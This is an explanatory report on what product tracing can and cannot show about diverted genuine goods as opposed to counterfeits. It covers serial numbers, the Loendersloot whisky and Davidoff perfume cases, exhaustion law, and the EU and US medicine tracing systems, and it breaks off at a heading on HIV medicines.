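# Diverted genuine goods and counterfeits: what product tracing can and cannot show

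## What an authenticity check shows and what it leaves out

Product tracing is the practice of marking goods and keeping records about them so that people can later check what an item is or where it has been. Makers put holograms, security inks, numbered labels and radio tags on goods such as perfume, medicines and car parts, and customs officers, pharmacists and shoppers read them. Much of this effort is aimed at counterfeits. *Traceability across the Value Chain* (Probst, Frideres and Pedersen, 2015), a case study for the European Commission, says that anti-counterfeiting methods have two purposes, to make copying too expensive to be profitable and to let people verify that an item is authentic.

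In some trades, the problem is instead that genuine goods are sent to the wrong place. A wholesaler resells whisky abroad against the distiller's wishes, a smuggler carries untaxed cigarettes over a border, or a front company buys AI chips for a customer that export law bars from having them. A treaty to limit AI chips would face the same problem, since a party that wanted to cheat would hide genuine, working chips and have no use for fake ones.

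### The terms

A counterfeit is an item falsely presented as a particular maker's product, or as having a grade or condition it lacks. A worn chip relabeled as new is therefore counterfeit, even if the right factory made it. Diversion is the movement of a genuine item to a place, buyer or use for which it was not sold or licensed, and it may be lawful or unlawful.

The grey market is trade in genuine goods outside the channels their maker authorised. Parallel trade is a narrower category, in which a trader buys genuine goods in one country and resells them in another without the maker's consent. It is often lawful, because under the rule of exhaustion a maker's right to control resale ends with the first authorised sale, though countries differ on whether a sale abroad counts. The International Trademark Association's fact sheet *Parallel Imports (Gray Market Goods)* uses the two terms as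 synonyms and stresses that the goods are genuine. Matthews and Munoz Tellez, in *Parallel Trade*, also distinguish parallel trade from trade in pirated or counterfeit products. Border law makes a similar distinction. According to KEI, an intellectual property non-profit, the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement requires members to let right holders ask customs to stop counterfeit trademark goods and pirated copies. Members may but need not extend this to other infringements.

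*Anti-counterfeiting technology*, from the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), defines authentication as verifying a product's claimed identity and attributes. It defines tracking and tracing as determining the intended, current or past locations of a unique item along the supply chain. Authentication therefore compares an item with the claim on its label, and a label seldom names the person entitled to hold the item.

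Many common markers can only authenticate a product. EUIPO's *Chemical & Physical Technologies* describes special substances used mainly to authenticate products without identifying the individual item, and EUIPO's *Marking Technologies* describes security inks and graphic patterns in much the same way. EUIPO's *Electronic Technologies*, by contrast, describes radio tags that identify, authenticate and track products. But Probst and colleagues reported in 2015 that holograms and tamper-evident closures led the market, and an ordinary hologram holds no information about where a product has been.

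To follow one unit, a maker has to be able to tell it from all the others. Serialisation makes this possible by giving each unit its own number. GS1 (2017), the non-profit behind the common barcode, distinguishes three levels of identification in its Global Traceability Standard: the class (a product model), the batch (the units from one production run) and the instance (a single unit). A maker needs an instance-level number to show that a particular unit was diverted.

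Track and trace means recording where a unit is and has been as it moves through the supply chain. A custody record lists who held the unit, when they held it, and to whom they passed it. GS1 distinguishes custody from ownership, which matters in practice for diversion because a loan or lease moves goods without changing who owns them.

### Genuine or fake, in place or out of place

A chart in GS1's *The need for global standards and solutions to combat counterfeiting* (2013) splits supply chain security into two questions, whether the object is genuine and whether the chain of custody is intact. The answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations. In the table below, "place" also means the intended buyer or use.

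| The item | Example | Check for fakes | Custody record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, intended place | A bottle in an authorised shop | Passes | Agrees |
| Genuine, unintended place | The same bottle in a country the maker did not sell it for | Passes | Disagrees, if someone reads the number there and looks it up |
| Fake, intended place | A copy slipped into an authorised distributor's pallet | Fails | No entry for an invented number; may agree if the copy carries the number of the bottle it replaced |
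| Fake, unintended place | A copy on a market stall | Fails | No entry for an invented number; a copied number clashes with the real bottle's entry |

(A good copy can of course fool a weak check. The table assumes a check that works.)

An authenticity check can miss diverted goods, and tracing can miss counterfeits. GS1 lists replacing part of a genuine pallet with fakes among counterfeiters' known tricks. If they also copy the numbers, the paperwork stays in order even though the goods are fake. This is presumably why the International Organization for Standardization's *Performance criteria for authentication solutions used to combat counterfeiting of material goods* (2012) left tracking systems out of its scope, stating that track and trace "on its own is not an authentication solution".

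An authenticity check does not detect diversion, because a genuine bottle diverted abroad still passes. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2020) kept this sentence from the 2012 standard it replaced: "Counterfeiting needs to be kept separate from diversion."

### Why a check for fakes misses diversion

ISO's *Security and resilience* (2022) describes a typical number check. An inspector, who may be a customs officer or a shopper, looks for an object's unique identifier and sends it as a query. A routing service passes the query to a verification service, which determines whether the identifier exists in its domain. The reply mainly indicates whether the identifier is valid. It may also include details about the object from a database, limited to what the inspector has a right to see. Systems can also include supply-chain traceability, but that is outside the document's scope.

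An authenticity check requires someone to have the unit in hand, so a unit in a warehouse that no inspector visits raises no alarm. Firms can be unaware of where even their own genuine goods are. GS1's 2013 paper cites research from 2007 on American and European food manufacturers, which took 42 days on average to complete a recall and could at best locate 43 percent of the affected products in the most serious category. GS1 promotes tracing standards and so has an interest in citing poor results, and food in 2007 is very different from serialised electronics. Still, these companies were trying to find goods that nobody was hiding. The same paper reports that Ireland's national centre for haemophilia treatment could recall products across more than two hundred locations within ten minutes, but its system covered a small, closed group of sites, and everyone involved wanted the recall to work.

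Fakes and diverted goods differ most in how willing buyers are to check them. Buyers deceived by a fake have reason to want it detected, because they didn't get what they paid for. They may still not check, which ISO's 2020 standard attributes to trust, lack of time, tempting prices and unfamiliarity with the product. A clearer hologram or a quicker phone app helps with some of these obstacles, because these buyers already want to know whether the product is genuine.

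A buyer who knowingly takes a diverted item has received what they paid for. KPMG's *Gray markets* (2016), a study of technology manufacturers and their sales partners, describes resellers who cannot match deeply discounted grey-market prices and knowingly join the grey market themselves. These buyers might welcome a hologram, since it lets them check that the broker has not sold them a fake. But they have good reason to avoid a check that leaves a record, such as an online query in a system that keeps the inspector logs ISO recommends.

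Probst and colleagues, however, cite a British survey that found buying fakes commonplace and socially accepted, so many people who buy them are not deceived. Shoppers can also buy parallel imports in good faith. INTA suggests that manufacturers write warranties that buyers of grey-market goods can use only by returning the goods to the place of original purchase. This gives an innocent buyer a reason to ask how the goods reached the seller as well as whether they are genuine, but it does little to deter someone who has already accounted for the lost warranty when judging the price.

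A valid serial number identifies an item but not who holds it. To link the item to a person, someone must keep a second record up to date. Even a full tracing system may not identify the final user. According to GS1's 2017 standard, consumers and patients often do not count as parties to the system, and the other parties very often do not know who they are. This hardly matters for a bottle of whisky, but it does matter when a restriction is meant to control who ends up using the goods.

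### Ten thousand units

Suppose a manufacturer makes 10,000 units, gives each a serial number and records it in a register. It sells 2,500 units to each of four distributors, each with the right to sell in one country. One distributor passes 300 units to a broker, who ships them somewhere the manufacturer never agreed to.

If inspectors scan every unit, including the 300 diverted ones, all 10,000 pass because their numbers are all in the register. All 10,000 would also pass if the distributor had diverted nothing, so a clean result is no evidence either way. By contrast, if 300 fakes were mixed in among the 10,000 genuine units, a random check of only 100 items would include at least one fake about 95 times in 100. More scanning doesn't help detect diverted units as long as the scan only checks whether the number exists.

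The cheapest addition is a column for the first buyer. A scan abroad can then return the distributor's name along with the word "valid", making it clear that the distributor doesn't match the place of the scan. If people abroad scan 20 of the 300 diverted units, the maker learns about those 20 and the distributor they came through, but not about the other 280. The column also doesn't show whether the distributor or one of its customers made the improper sale.

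A record of each transfer narrows that down, since the trail of those 20 units ends at the last holder who made an entry. But such a record is easy to falsify. KPMG describes partners who obtain discounted stock by inventing customers or inflating their orders, and a distributor who books 300 units to a shop that does not exist has a record that looks complete. The remedy is to have the receiver confirm each delivery. GS1's 2017 standard calls for records of receipts as well as shipments, so 300 units shipped without a matching receipt stand out even if nobody has scanned any of them. However, a receiver who is in on the scheme can confirm a delivery that went elsewhere. Another obstacle is that each firm keeps its own data, and GS1 conceded in 2017 that its standards for finding and trusting the records of companies further along the chain were not yet ready for market.

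The remaining record is expected stock. Say the distributor received 2,500 units and has reported 2,100 sales. It should hold 400. A visitor counts 100 on the shelves:

2,500 received − 2,100 sold − 100 found = 300 missing

The visitor can also identify the 300 missing items by comparing the numbers on the shelves with the list of unsold ones. This inventory check works without anyone finding the diverted goods, but it doesn't show where they went. It fails if the distributor records a false sale of the 300 to the invented shop, because reported sales then rise to 2,400, expected stock falls to 100, and the count agrees. The maker then needs confirmation from the receiver or a visit to the shop's address.

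### When serial numbers do expose diversion

Brand owners who use serial numbers would say the numbers are more useful than this suggests, and ISO standards give that view some support. The 2020 standard that tells readers to distinguish counterfeiting from diversion also lists preventing diversion as a use of authentication solutions. EUIPO's *ISO Standards* describes a companion document, ISO 22384, as a guide to protecting products against several types of fraud, including the grey market.

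In KPMG's survey, 90 percent of manufacturers said they used serial numbers to identify grey-market or counterfeit activity, and 82 percent required distributors to track and report the numbers on sales to customers. The survey covered only nine companies, and the percentages fit ten or eleven answers better than nine. Still, the method can work. If someone finds a unit in the wrong market and reports its serial number, the maker can look up which distributor had it. Some manufacturers send anonymous buyers to make test purchases for this purpose. Manufacturers can also detect some abuses from discount claims alone, without finding the unit. KPMG's respondents described two resellers claiming a discount on products with the same serial numbers.

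It is harder to say how much serial numbers reduce diversion. Of the manufacturers, 63 percent thought that grey-market activity had grown since 2008, while 47 percent of distributors reported that grey-market goods had become less available. Both groups have reasons to answer as they did, and neither answer isolates the effect of serial numbers. One manufacturer's remark that staff validated serial numbers ad hoc, when something irregular such as a whistle-blower's report came up, may be more informative than the percentages.

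The value of the method depends mostly on how likely someone is to read a stray unit and report it. In the example of the 300 units, where the first buyer is on record, suppose each unit has an independent chance of 1 in 100 of being read and reported. The maker then has a probability of about 95 percent of hearing of at least one, which is enough to point to the distributor. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability drops to about 3 percent. For goods on open sale in foreign shops, the chance may well be around 1 in 100 or better. It can be far lower if the buyer knows the goods were diverted, keeps them locked away and never resells them.

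## Whisky and perfume: codes that trace resale and the law that limits them

Whisky and perfume suit tracing by serial number because shops display them openly, where a maker's test buyers can find them. Courts examined such codes in two disputes, one over Scotch whisky in the Netherlands and one over Davidoff cologne in the United States. In both, someone in the resale trade had removed the codes.

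### From a bottle back to a distributor

When a test buyer finds a bottle in the wrong market, the maker can check its code against shipping records. The result depends on what the code identifies, and a lot number identifies only the batch. Suppose a distiller splits one lot between importers in Spain and Greece, and a bottle from it appears in a Danish shop. Either importer could be the source. If a second stray bottle comes from a lot that went to Spain and Portugal, the Spanish importer becomes the main suspect, although the Greek and Portuguese importers could each be the source of one bottle.

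A code unique to each bottle removes this ambiguity. In *Zino Davidoff SA v. CVS Corp* (2009), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described such a code on Davidoff's Cool Water fragrances. It contained the time and place of production, the production line, the ingredients, the distributor and the intended customer. The court called it a UPC, for "unique production code". The lawyers Bromberg and Paltiel note that it is different from the ordinary barcode, which is also called a UPC.

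To recall a faulty lot, a maker needs shipping records that show which distributors received the bottles with a given code. The same records show which distributor received a diverted bottle, so a maker that can carry out a targeted recall can usually trace diverted goods too, at least to the first buyer. The codes also help detect counterfeits. According to the Second Circuit, putting a unique number on every unit is expensive, so counterfeiters generally leave the numbers off or repeat a few invented ones. Investigators look for bottles with missing or repeated numbers. The court cases were difficult because a maker can truthfully say that its codes protect customers while also using them to police its distributors.

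Once the maker knows the distributor, it can cut off supplies or threaten to. It does not need to identify any of the traders in between. (Serial numbers on AI servers can lead to a first buyer in the same way.)

### Exhaustion in Europe and the United States

Much diversion of consumer goods is lawful because of exhaustion, the first-sale rule that applies to trade marks, copyrights and patents. In the US Supreme Court case *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc* (2013), Justice Breyer traced the rule to the 17th-century English jurist Lord Coke, who wrote that a man who sells his whole interest in a horse cannot bar the buyer from reselling it.

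For trade marks in the European Union, a first sale outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) does not exhaust the owner's rights. The European Court of Justice (1998) settled this in a case about spectacles. In October 1995 the Austrian maker Silhouette sold 21,000 out-of-fashion frames to a Bulgarian company for $261,450. It told its representative to instruct the buyer to resell them only in Bulgaria or the former Soviet Union. By December the frames were on sale in Austria at Hartlauer, a discount chain that Silhouette refused to supply. Hartlauer advertised that it had obtained 21,000 of them abroad. The Austrian courts could not find out who had sold them to Hartlauer, or whether the representative had passed on the instruction.

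Neither gap mattered to the ruling. The Court held that trade mark owners exhaust their rights only in goods that they have put on the market inside the area, or allowed others to put there. It also barred member states from adopting a broader rule, such as the one Austria previously had and Sweden's government thought permissible. The Court reasoned that barriers would arise within the common market if traders could freely import goods first sold outside the area into some member states but not others. A record of where goods were first sold can therefore determine whether a resale is lawful. The brand owner generally cannot object if a French shop resells a bottle first sold in Spain, but could object if the bottle was first sold in Bulgaria in 1995, when Bulgaria was outside the area.

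American law gives resellers more freedom. Supap Kirtsaeng, a Thai mathematics student in the United States, asked friends and family to buy English-language textbooks cheaply in Thailand and mail them to him for resale. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley and Sons* (2013) puts his profit at roughly $100,000. The publisher's Asian editions carried a notice forbidding export to other regions. A jury awarded the publisher $600,000, but the Supreme Court ruled for Kirtsaeng, holding that a buyer may import and resell copies lawfully made abroad.

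Four years later the Court applied the same principle to patents. *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017) concerned printer cartridges that other companies refilled and resold. Lexmark had sold some of them in the United States under restrictions and others abroad, and it lost on both groups. According to Justia's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017), a patent owner may be able to enforce a resale restriction under contract law but not through a patent suit. A contract normally binds only its parties, so the maker has a claim against the customer who broke the agreement but not against someone who bought the cartridge later.

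In the perfume case, the Second Circuit stated the general American trade mark rule that selling genuine goods under their true mark does not infringe, even if the mark's owner did not authorise the sale. Davidoff won under exceptions to that rule for goods that do not meet the owner's quality controls and goods that differ materially from the authorised product.

### The case for free resale

Free resale tends to lower prices. Low prices were Hartlauer's chief selling point, and Kirtsaeng's customers presumably paid less than the American list price. Breyer wrote that competition, including the freedom to resell, can work to the consumer's advantage. Similarly, the European Court of Justice (1997) said in its whisky ruling that trade mark rights are not meant to help owners divide national markets and so preserve price differences.

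Control over resale would also affect people outside parallel trade. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc* mentions libraries, which might have needed permission to lend the many overseas-printed books in their collections. Breyer observed that under the publisher's reading, someone who bought a poster in Canada could not display it in America without the copyright owner's consent. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) reports that in the Lexmark case, Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of used cars, which people can resell without fear of a patent suit.

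In the makers' defense, some price differences help poorer buyers, and a publisher that cannot keep cheap Thai copies out of the United States may raise its prices in Thailand. Silhouette and Davidoff also worried that sales by discounters would harm their image. But with spectacles or cologne, unwanted resale mostly hurts the maker's profits, and that seems a weak reason to restrict what owners may do with their property.

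### Whisky bottles without their numbers

Frits Loendersloot ran a Dutch transport and warehousing firm whose customers included parallel traders, who bought Scotch whisky in countries where it was cheap and resold it where it was expensive. In 1990 fifteen producers sued him, among them the companies behind Ballantine's, Johnnie Walker and Glenfiddich. They accused him of removing identification numbers from bottles and packaging, and of peeling off labels and reattaching them or replacing them with copies. Some numbers were on the labels and others on the glass underneath. Advocate General Jacobs called removing the numbers "decoding" in his advisory opinion to the European Court of Justice in *Loendersloot* (1997).

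Loendersloot said that the producers used the numbers to combat parallel trade by retracing the route of bottles that appeared in the "wrong" markets. He argued that authorised dealers feared sanctions if the producers could identify them, so his customers would have no supply unless the numbers were removed. The producers denied any wish to divide markets and said that they used the numbers to recall defective products and fight counterfeiting. Jacobs remarked that the two sides could not even agree on how many numbers a bottle carried.

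Both accounts of the purpose could have been true. EU law already required food and drink to carry a mark identifying the lot, and a press summary on European Sources Online, written before the ruling, called the lot number vital for recalls. But a lot number is useful in a recall only if the producer knows where the lot went, and the producer can also use that knowledge to look for the source of diverted goods.

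The Dutch courts disagreed about what the law protected. The first court prohibited removal of the numbers. The appeal court lifted that ban but ruled it unlawful to remove and reattach a trade-marked label, so a number hidden under a label was better protected than one on bare glass. The Dutch Supreme Court then asked the European Court whether the rules on free movement of goods allowed the producers to use their trade marks to stop such relabelling.

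The Court adapted a test from earlier cases about parallel traders who repackaged medicines. A trade mark owner may stop a trader from relabelling goods already on the EU market, unless all of these conditions hold:

- the owner's objection would contribute to an artificial division of the markets between member states;
- the relabelling cannot affect the original condition of the product;
- the new presentation is not liable to damage the reputation of the mark or its owner;
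- the trader tells the owner before putting the relabelled goods on sale.

The argument was mainly about the artificial division of markets. The European Court of Justice accepted that traders might need to remove the numbers, because dealers who feared sanctions might otherwise refuse to supply those traders. It also accepted that producers might need the numbers to comply with the lot-marking law, recall faulty products or combat counterfeits. The Court held that if producers had applied the numbers for such purposes, using a trade mark to prevent their removal did not contribute to an artificial division of markets. It left the Dutch courts to apply this to the facts.

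A legitimate purpose therefore protects the code even if the maker also uses it against parallel traders. Drinks producers can meet this condition fairly easily because the law requires a lot mark. Jacobs had proposed a rule more favourable to traders. He thought an importer must be able to relabel where parallel trade depends on it, provided the product's origin, condition and reputation do not suffer. He also thought trade mark rights alone could not prevent removal of the numbers, but he left open whether other laws might, such as the rule on lot marks.

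The Court did not approve the use of codes to police dealers. It said that if a maker has legitimate reasons for its codes but also uses them to combat parallel trade, traders should seek protection under EU competition law. The producers themselves said that punishing dealers for supplying parallel traders would breach the competition rules, but the Court did not decide whether they had punished any. A maker can therefore keep the code on the bottle, but it takes a legal risk if it acts against the dealer that the code identifies.

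This protection may be hard to use. The maker reads the code in private, and a dealer who loses supplies has to show that it was because of resale. A parallel trader who complains may also expose their source. Scraping off the code avoids both problems, which may be why traders paid to have it done.

### Perfume bottles without their codes

Davidoff sold Cool Water only through luxury retailers and declined to supply CVS, an American drugstore chain. CVS got the product elsewhere, and Davidoff fragrances were among its top sellers. Davidoff found counterfeits among CVS's stock in 1998 and 2005, and each time CVS promised to remove them and buy only from authorised distributors. In 2006 Davidoff found fakes still on sale and sued.

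A court let Davidoff inspect CVS's undistributed stock, and Davidoff found 16,600 items without their codes. Someone had cut pieces out of boxes and labels, wiped codes away with chemicals and ground down the bottoms of bottles. CVS agreed to stop selling counterfeits but did not agree to stop selling the goods with missing codes. Davidoff then asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The trial court granted it in 2007, and the Second Circuit upheld it in 2009.

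Davidoff said it used the codes to detect counterfeits and to find and correct defects. It trained retailers, private investigators and customs officers to look for missing codes or known fake codes. An executive testified that the company had also used the codes to deal with under-filled bottles, faulty dispensers and bad packaging.

CVS called these reasons a pretext and argued that the codes' true purpose was to find grey-market goods. It said that the codes were in small print, that Davidoff did not make retailers and customers aware of them, and that Davidoff had never carried out the kind of targeted recall it said it needed them for. CVS also said that the presence or absence of a code did not prove whether a bottle was genuine.

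The judges accepted that a code might not settle whether one bottle was authentic, but they were concerned with the risk across the whole stock. Removing codes makes counterfeits harder to find, so any given bottle on the shelf is more likely to be fake. Once someone has cut the codes off genuine bottles, a missing code no longer singles out a fake. Davidoff, for example, had not tested the 16,600 items and could not yet determine how many were counterfeit, if any.

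The court found that the controls were established, legitimate, substantial and not a pretext, that Davidoff followed them, and that sales bypassing them would reduce the value of its mark. It acknowledged that the codes might also help Davidoff catch distributors who sold outside the authorised network, but considered this an extra benefit that did not undermine the legitimate purposes. It added that "different questions would arise" if the codes had served only to control distribution.

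The visible damage left by the cutting, grinding and chemicals was a separate reason for the injunction. The court thought that shoppers might suspect a mutilated box was stolen or defective, which made a decoded bottle materially different from an intact one. This reasoning could protect even a code that a maker used only to police resale, as long as removing it left marks that a buyer would notice. By contrast, an English court considering a similar complaint from Davidoff in *Zino Davidoff SA v A and G Imports Ltd* (1999) had found that removing a numbering mark did not materially reduce the product's quality.

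The European and American judges reached similar results on codes with mixed purposes, but they viewed the tracing of resale differently. The judges in Luxembourg saw it as a possible threat to trade between member states, which competition law might have to correct, while those in New York saw it as a harmless by-product of quality control. The European test can also protect a trader who relabels neatly and gives notice, if the maker's numbers have no legitimate purpose. The American ruling gave CVS no comparable way to sell bottles with their codes removed.

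### Why commercial tracing often stops at the first sale

A maker that wanted to follow its bottles beyond the distributor would need wholesalers and shops to read each code and report each sale. This would add costs at every step, and applying unique numbers is already expensive. The maker has no contract with most of these firms and cannot compel them to take part. Where exhaustion applies, it also has no general right to stop the resales it would discover, and in Europe it may break competition law if it uses the information to punish a dealer.

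The maker also gets much of what it wants from tracing the first link alone. A distributor that expects the maker to trace stray bottles has a reason to choose its customers carefully, even if the maker never learns who they are. But the rest of the route stays unknown. Silhouette knew its Bulgarian buyer from its own sale, and litigation still did not reveal who had supplied Hartlauer. Breyer cited the difficulty of tracing as one argument for exhaustion, because the rule spares courts from trying to enforce restrictions on "difficult-to-trace, readily movable goods" and from the selective enforcement that would result.

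Makers can keep more control over their goods by leasing or licensing them instead of selling them. The American first-sale rule protects owners but not lessees, and Breyer gave the example of cinemas that leased their films. Ropes & Gray report that the Supreme Court likewise distinguished sales from licences in the Lexmark case, and a patent owner can impose restrictions under a licence. A lease gives the maker a continuing claim to the item and a reason to know where it is. Leasing is impractical for a bottle of whisky but more plausible for expensive equipment.

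Exhaustion limits only the maker's rights. It does not prevent a government from requiring later owners to keep records, or from banning certain resales, as export controls do.

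## Medicines: checks at the pharmacy and genuine packs in the wrong channel

Governments require later owners of medicines to check codes or keep records, which distillers and perfume makers could not do alone for their own products. In the European Union, a pharmacist scans each pack of prescription medicine against a database before handing it to a patient. In the United States, every owner gives the next one a record of the sale. Both systems are meant to keep dangerous products away from patients, but they treat a genuine pack in the wrong channel differently.

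### The European code, from upload to dispensing

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 requires safety features on the packaging of most prescription medicines. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), which has applied since February 2019, though Belgium, Greece and Italy already had national systems and could wait until February 2025. This account follows the original text, which the EU has since amended.

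Each pack has a two-dimensional barcode and a seal or similar device that shows whether someone has opened it. The barcode holds a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the batch number, the expiry date and, in some countries, a national reimbursement number. Makers must generate the serial numbers at random, so that a forger has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing one.

Before a batch goes on sale, the company that holds the marketing authorisation uploads the codes to a network of databases called repositories, which the makers pay for. It also lists the countries where it plans to sell the packs and the wholesalers it has appointed to distribute them. National repositories in those countries store the codes, and a central hub passes on queries from elsewhere in the EU.

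Wholesalers must then verify returned packs, and packs bought from another wholesaler unless that wholesaler is the maker, the authorisation holder or one of the holder's appointed distributors. Past incidents had shown that fakes were more likely to enter by these routes. Other than returns, wholesalers do not have to scan packs supplied directly by the maker or an appointed distributor.

The main check comes when the pharmacist supplies the medicine. The pharmacist inspects the seal and scans the barcode, and the repository searches for an active code with the same product code and serial number. If it finds one, the pack counts as authentic and the pharmacist retires the code ("decommissions" it, in the regulation), so no pack with that code can pass again. Hospitals may do this at any time after delivery. If the check fails, the repository raises an alert. A pharmacist who then has reason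 to think the pack may not be authentic must withhold it and tell the authorities, and the repository's operator must investigate.

Retiring the code limits what a counterfeiter can gain by copying it. If someone prints one real code on 1,000 fake packs, only the first of the 1,001 packs to reach a pharmacist passes. The rest fail, including the real one if it was not first. The fakes could still pass a wholesaler's check before that first sale, because an ordinary wholesale check leaves the code active.

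### Movements that leave no entry

The repository logs every operation on a code and the user who performed it. The log has large gaps as a record of custody. For example, a pack might go from the maker to an appointed distributor, then to wholesaler B, wholesaler C and finally a pharmacy. The distributor doesn't have to scan it, and neither does B, because B bought it from an appointed distributor. C must scan it, because the maker hasn't appointed B. The log therefore contains the upload, C's check and the pharmacist's retirement of the code. It doesn't show that B had the pack or who sold it to C.

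The regulation also exempts C from checking a pack that changes owner but stays in the same wholesaler's hands, or one that moves between a wholesaler's own warehouses in one country. The Commission reasoned that the risk of falsification was negligible in both cases. That seems right for fakes, but someone investigating diversion would want to know about a change of owner.

Sales across borders inside the EU do not trigger an alert either. A pharmacist in Germany can verify and retire the code of a pack intended for Greece, because the hub forwards the query to the Greek repository. The databases record the intended country, so the software could in principle flag the mismatch, but the regulation requires the check to work in any member state to avoid hindering trade within the single market. Such trade is generally lawful under the rule of exhaustion, and an alert for every Greek pack in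 Germany would mostly inconvenience honest traders.

Before exporting a pack from the EU, a wholesaler must retire its code, and the system can mark the pack as exported. If a trader claims to have exported the pack but sells it to a French pharmacy, the pharmacist's scan fails. But if someone smuggles a pack out without scanning it, the code stays active and nobody gets an alert.

Leftover active codes could still be informative. Suppose a maker uploads 10,000 codes, pharmacists retire 9,700 and exporters retire 100, leaving 200 still active after the expiry date. Someone with access to the databases could count these, but the regulation doesn't list this count among the operations that the system must provide. The count also wouldn't show whether the 200 packs were on a shelf, in a rubbish tip or in another country.

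A dishonest pharmacy is another weakness, because it can sell packs illicitly without retiring their codes, which then remain valid for the next buyer. It can also try to reverse a retirement. The regulation allows this within 10 days, at the same premises, if the pack hasn't expired or been supplied to the public and has no record of recall, withdrawal or theft. The software can check the date, but it relies on the pharmacist to report truthfully that no patient received the pack.

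### New codes for parallel traders

Parallel traders often repackage medicines for the country where they will resell them. The new packaging may cover or remove the original code, which would prevent later verification of the pack unless the trader supplied a new code.

The regulation therefore sets out a procedure for replacing the code. The firm doing the repackaging must check the seal, verify the old code and retire it. It then applies a new one, called an "equivalent unique identifier", which must meet the destination country's rules on product codes and reimbursement numbers. Whoever places the repackaged medicine on the market uploads the new codes and informs the hub of the old and new codes and batch numbers.

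The hub links the old packs to the new ones by batch. Say a trader buys 300 packs from one Greek batch and 200 from another, and repackages them as a single German batch of 500. The hub links the two sets of retired codes to one set of 500 new codes, but it doesn't record which old pack became which new one. If the maker recalls the first Greek batch, the hub can show that the German batch contains some of it. The trader would have to recall all 500 packs unless its own records could narrow down which ones were affected.

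Loendersloot's customers wanted the numbers removed from their whisky because they could be used to identify the suppliers. Parallel traders in medicines can replace a number openly and still keep the supplier's identity private, because the European Commission restricted access to the log. A company may see only the data from its own operations, the general product information and the status of a code. A maker can learn that a code is no longer active, but not which pharmacy retired it. Even the operator of the repository needs written agreement from the companies concerned to read the log, unless it is investigating a possible falsification.

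National authorities have wider access. They may use the data to supervise the repositories, investigate possible falsification, administer reimbursement, and study the safety and use of medicines, but policing lawful resale is not a listed purpose.

A maker could presumably still record which wholesaler received which serial numbers and make test purchases, as Davidoff's codes would have allowed. But this method fails if the medicine has been repackaged and the box no longer carries the maker's number.

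### The American record of sales

The US Congress chose to follow ownership. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of November 2013, set out in FDA's *Title II of the Drug Quality and Security Act* (the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, regulates medicines), defines a transaction as a transfer of a product in which ownership changes. The Act describes three documents:

- Transaction information identifies the medicine, the number of containers, the lot, the date, the seller and the buyer.
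- Transaction history contains the same information for each earlier sale, back to the maker.
- A transaction statement is the seller's declaration that it is authorised, bought from an authorised seller, and did not knowingly ship suspect goods or provide false information.

The Act required companies to start passing these documents to one another by January 2015, on paper or electronically, and it allows them to trade only with partners that hold the necessary licence or registration. A buyer can therefore ask who owned the product before, which an EU scan does not show.

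The early version allowed shortcuts. A wholesaler that bought directly from the maker could leave out the lot number and the date of the first sale. A wholesaler further along had to trace the history back only to that direct buyer. This saved paperwork, but it also gave a forger fewer details to get right.

Congress planned to tighten the system in stages. By November 2017, makers had to start putting a serial number on each package. They also had to answer within 24 hours when an authorised trading partner asked whether a number matched one they had issued. In November 2023, ten years after the Act, companies were to begin exchanging the information electronically, including each package's serial number. If the FDA or a trading partner is investigating a suspect product, companies must also be able to help gather the records of every sale, going back to the maker.

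The records stop before the patient, because the Act does not count dispensing on prescription as a transaction. Transfers within a company, or among hospitals under common control, do not count either. The American serial number also works differently from the European code. The maker verifies the number on a package against those it issued, and these provisions do not require the pharmacist to retire the number when a patient collects the medicine.

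The American law, though, is stricter on diversion, at least on paper. It calls a product "illegitimate" if credible evidence shows that it is "counterfeit, diverted, or stolen". A maker that identifies such a product in its possession must quarantine it and, within 24 hours, notify the FDA and any immediate trading partners that may have received it. If there is only reason to believe that a product is diverted, it is "suspect" and must be quarantined and investigated. A discount shop may still be able to sell diverted perfume lawfully, but American companies must remove diverted medicine from the supply chain even if it is genuine.

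The Act does not define "diverted". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA's final guidance of 2023 interprets the term to cover more than medicine already dispensed to a patient. TraceLink, which sells tracing software, reports that the FDA counts packs labelled for a foreign market as diverted if someone brings them into the American supply chain by selling them to a trading partner. There are exceptions, such as imports that the FDA allows during a shortage. The freedom to resell that protected Kirtsaeng's textbooks would therefore be little help to a wholesaler with foreign-labelled pills.

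### Small pharmacies still have until late 2027

The package-level rules took legal effect on 27 November 2023, but many companies were not ready. *A Refill on Relief*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that the rules required investment in software, staff training and coordination with trading partners, and that the FDA gave the industry more time. The FDA's exemption for small pharmacies and other small dispensers was due to end on 27 November 2026.

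On 6 August 2026 the FDA extended the exemption for small dispensers by a year. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives the new end date as 27 November 2027. A dispenser qualifies if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time employees who are licensed pharmacists or qualified pharmacy technicians on 27 November 2026. The exemption also covers the dispenser's trading partners where applicable, and nobody needs to apply for it. A company outside this group that cannot comply has to ask for its own waiver.

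The delay gives the FDA time for a study, which Congress ordered in 2013, of whether small dispensers can get, afford and use the necessary equipment. The FDA must publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting. *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), from NCPA, the association of independent pharmacies, says that more than 500 small dispensers answered the survey. NCPA reminds its members that they still have to do business with authorised partners, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction data.

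The FDA does enforce some of these older duties. ArentFox Schiff describe a warning letter of 1 April to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which had handled products without the required identifier and could not show that it dealt only with authorised partners. For another year, though, electronic tracing will be weakest at its last step, the pharmacy.

### HIV medicines bought back from patients

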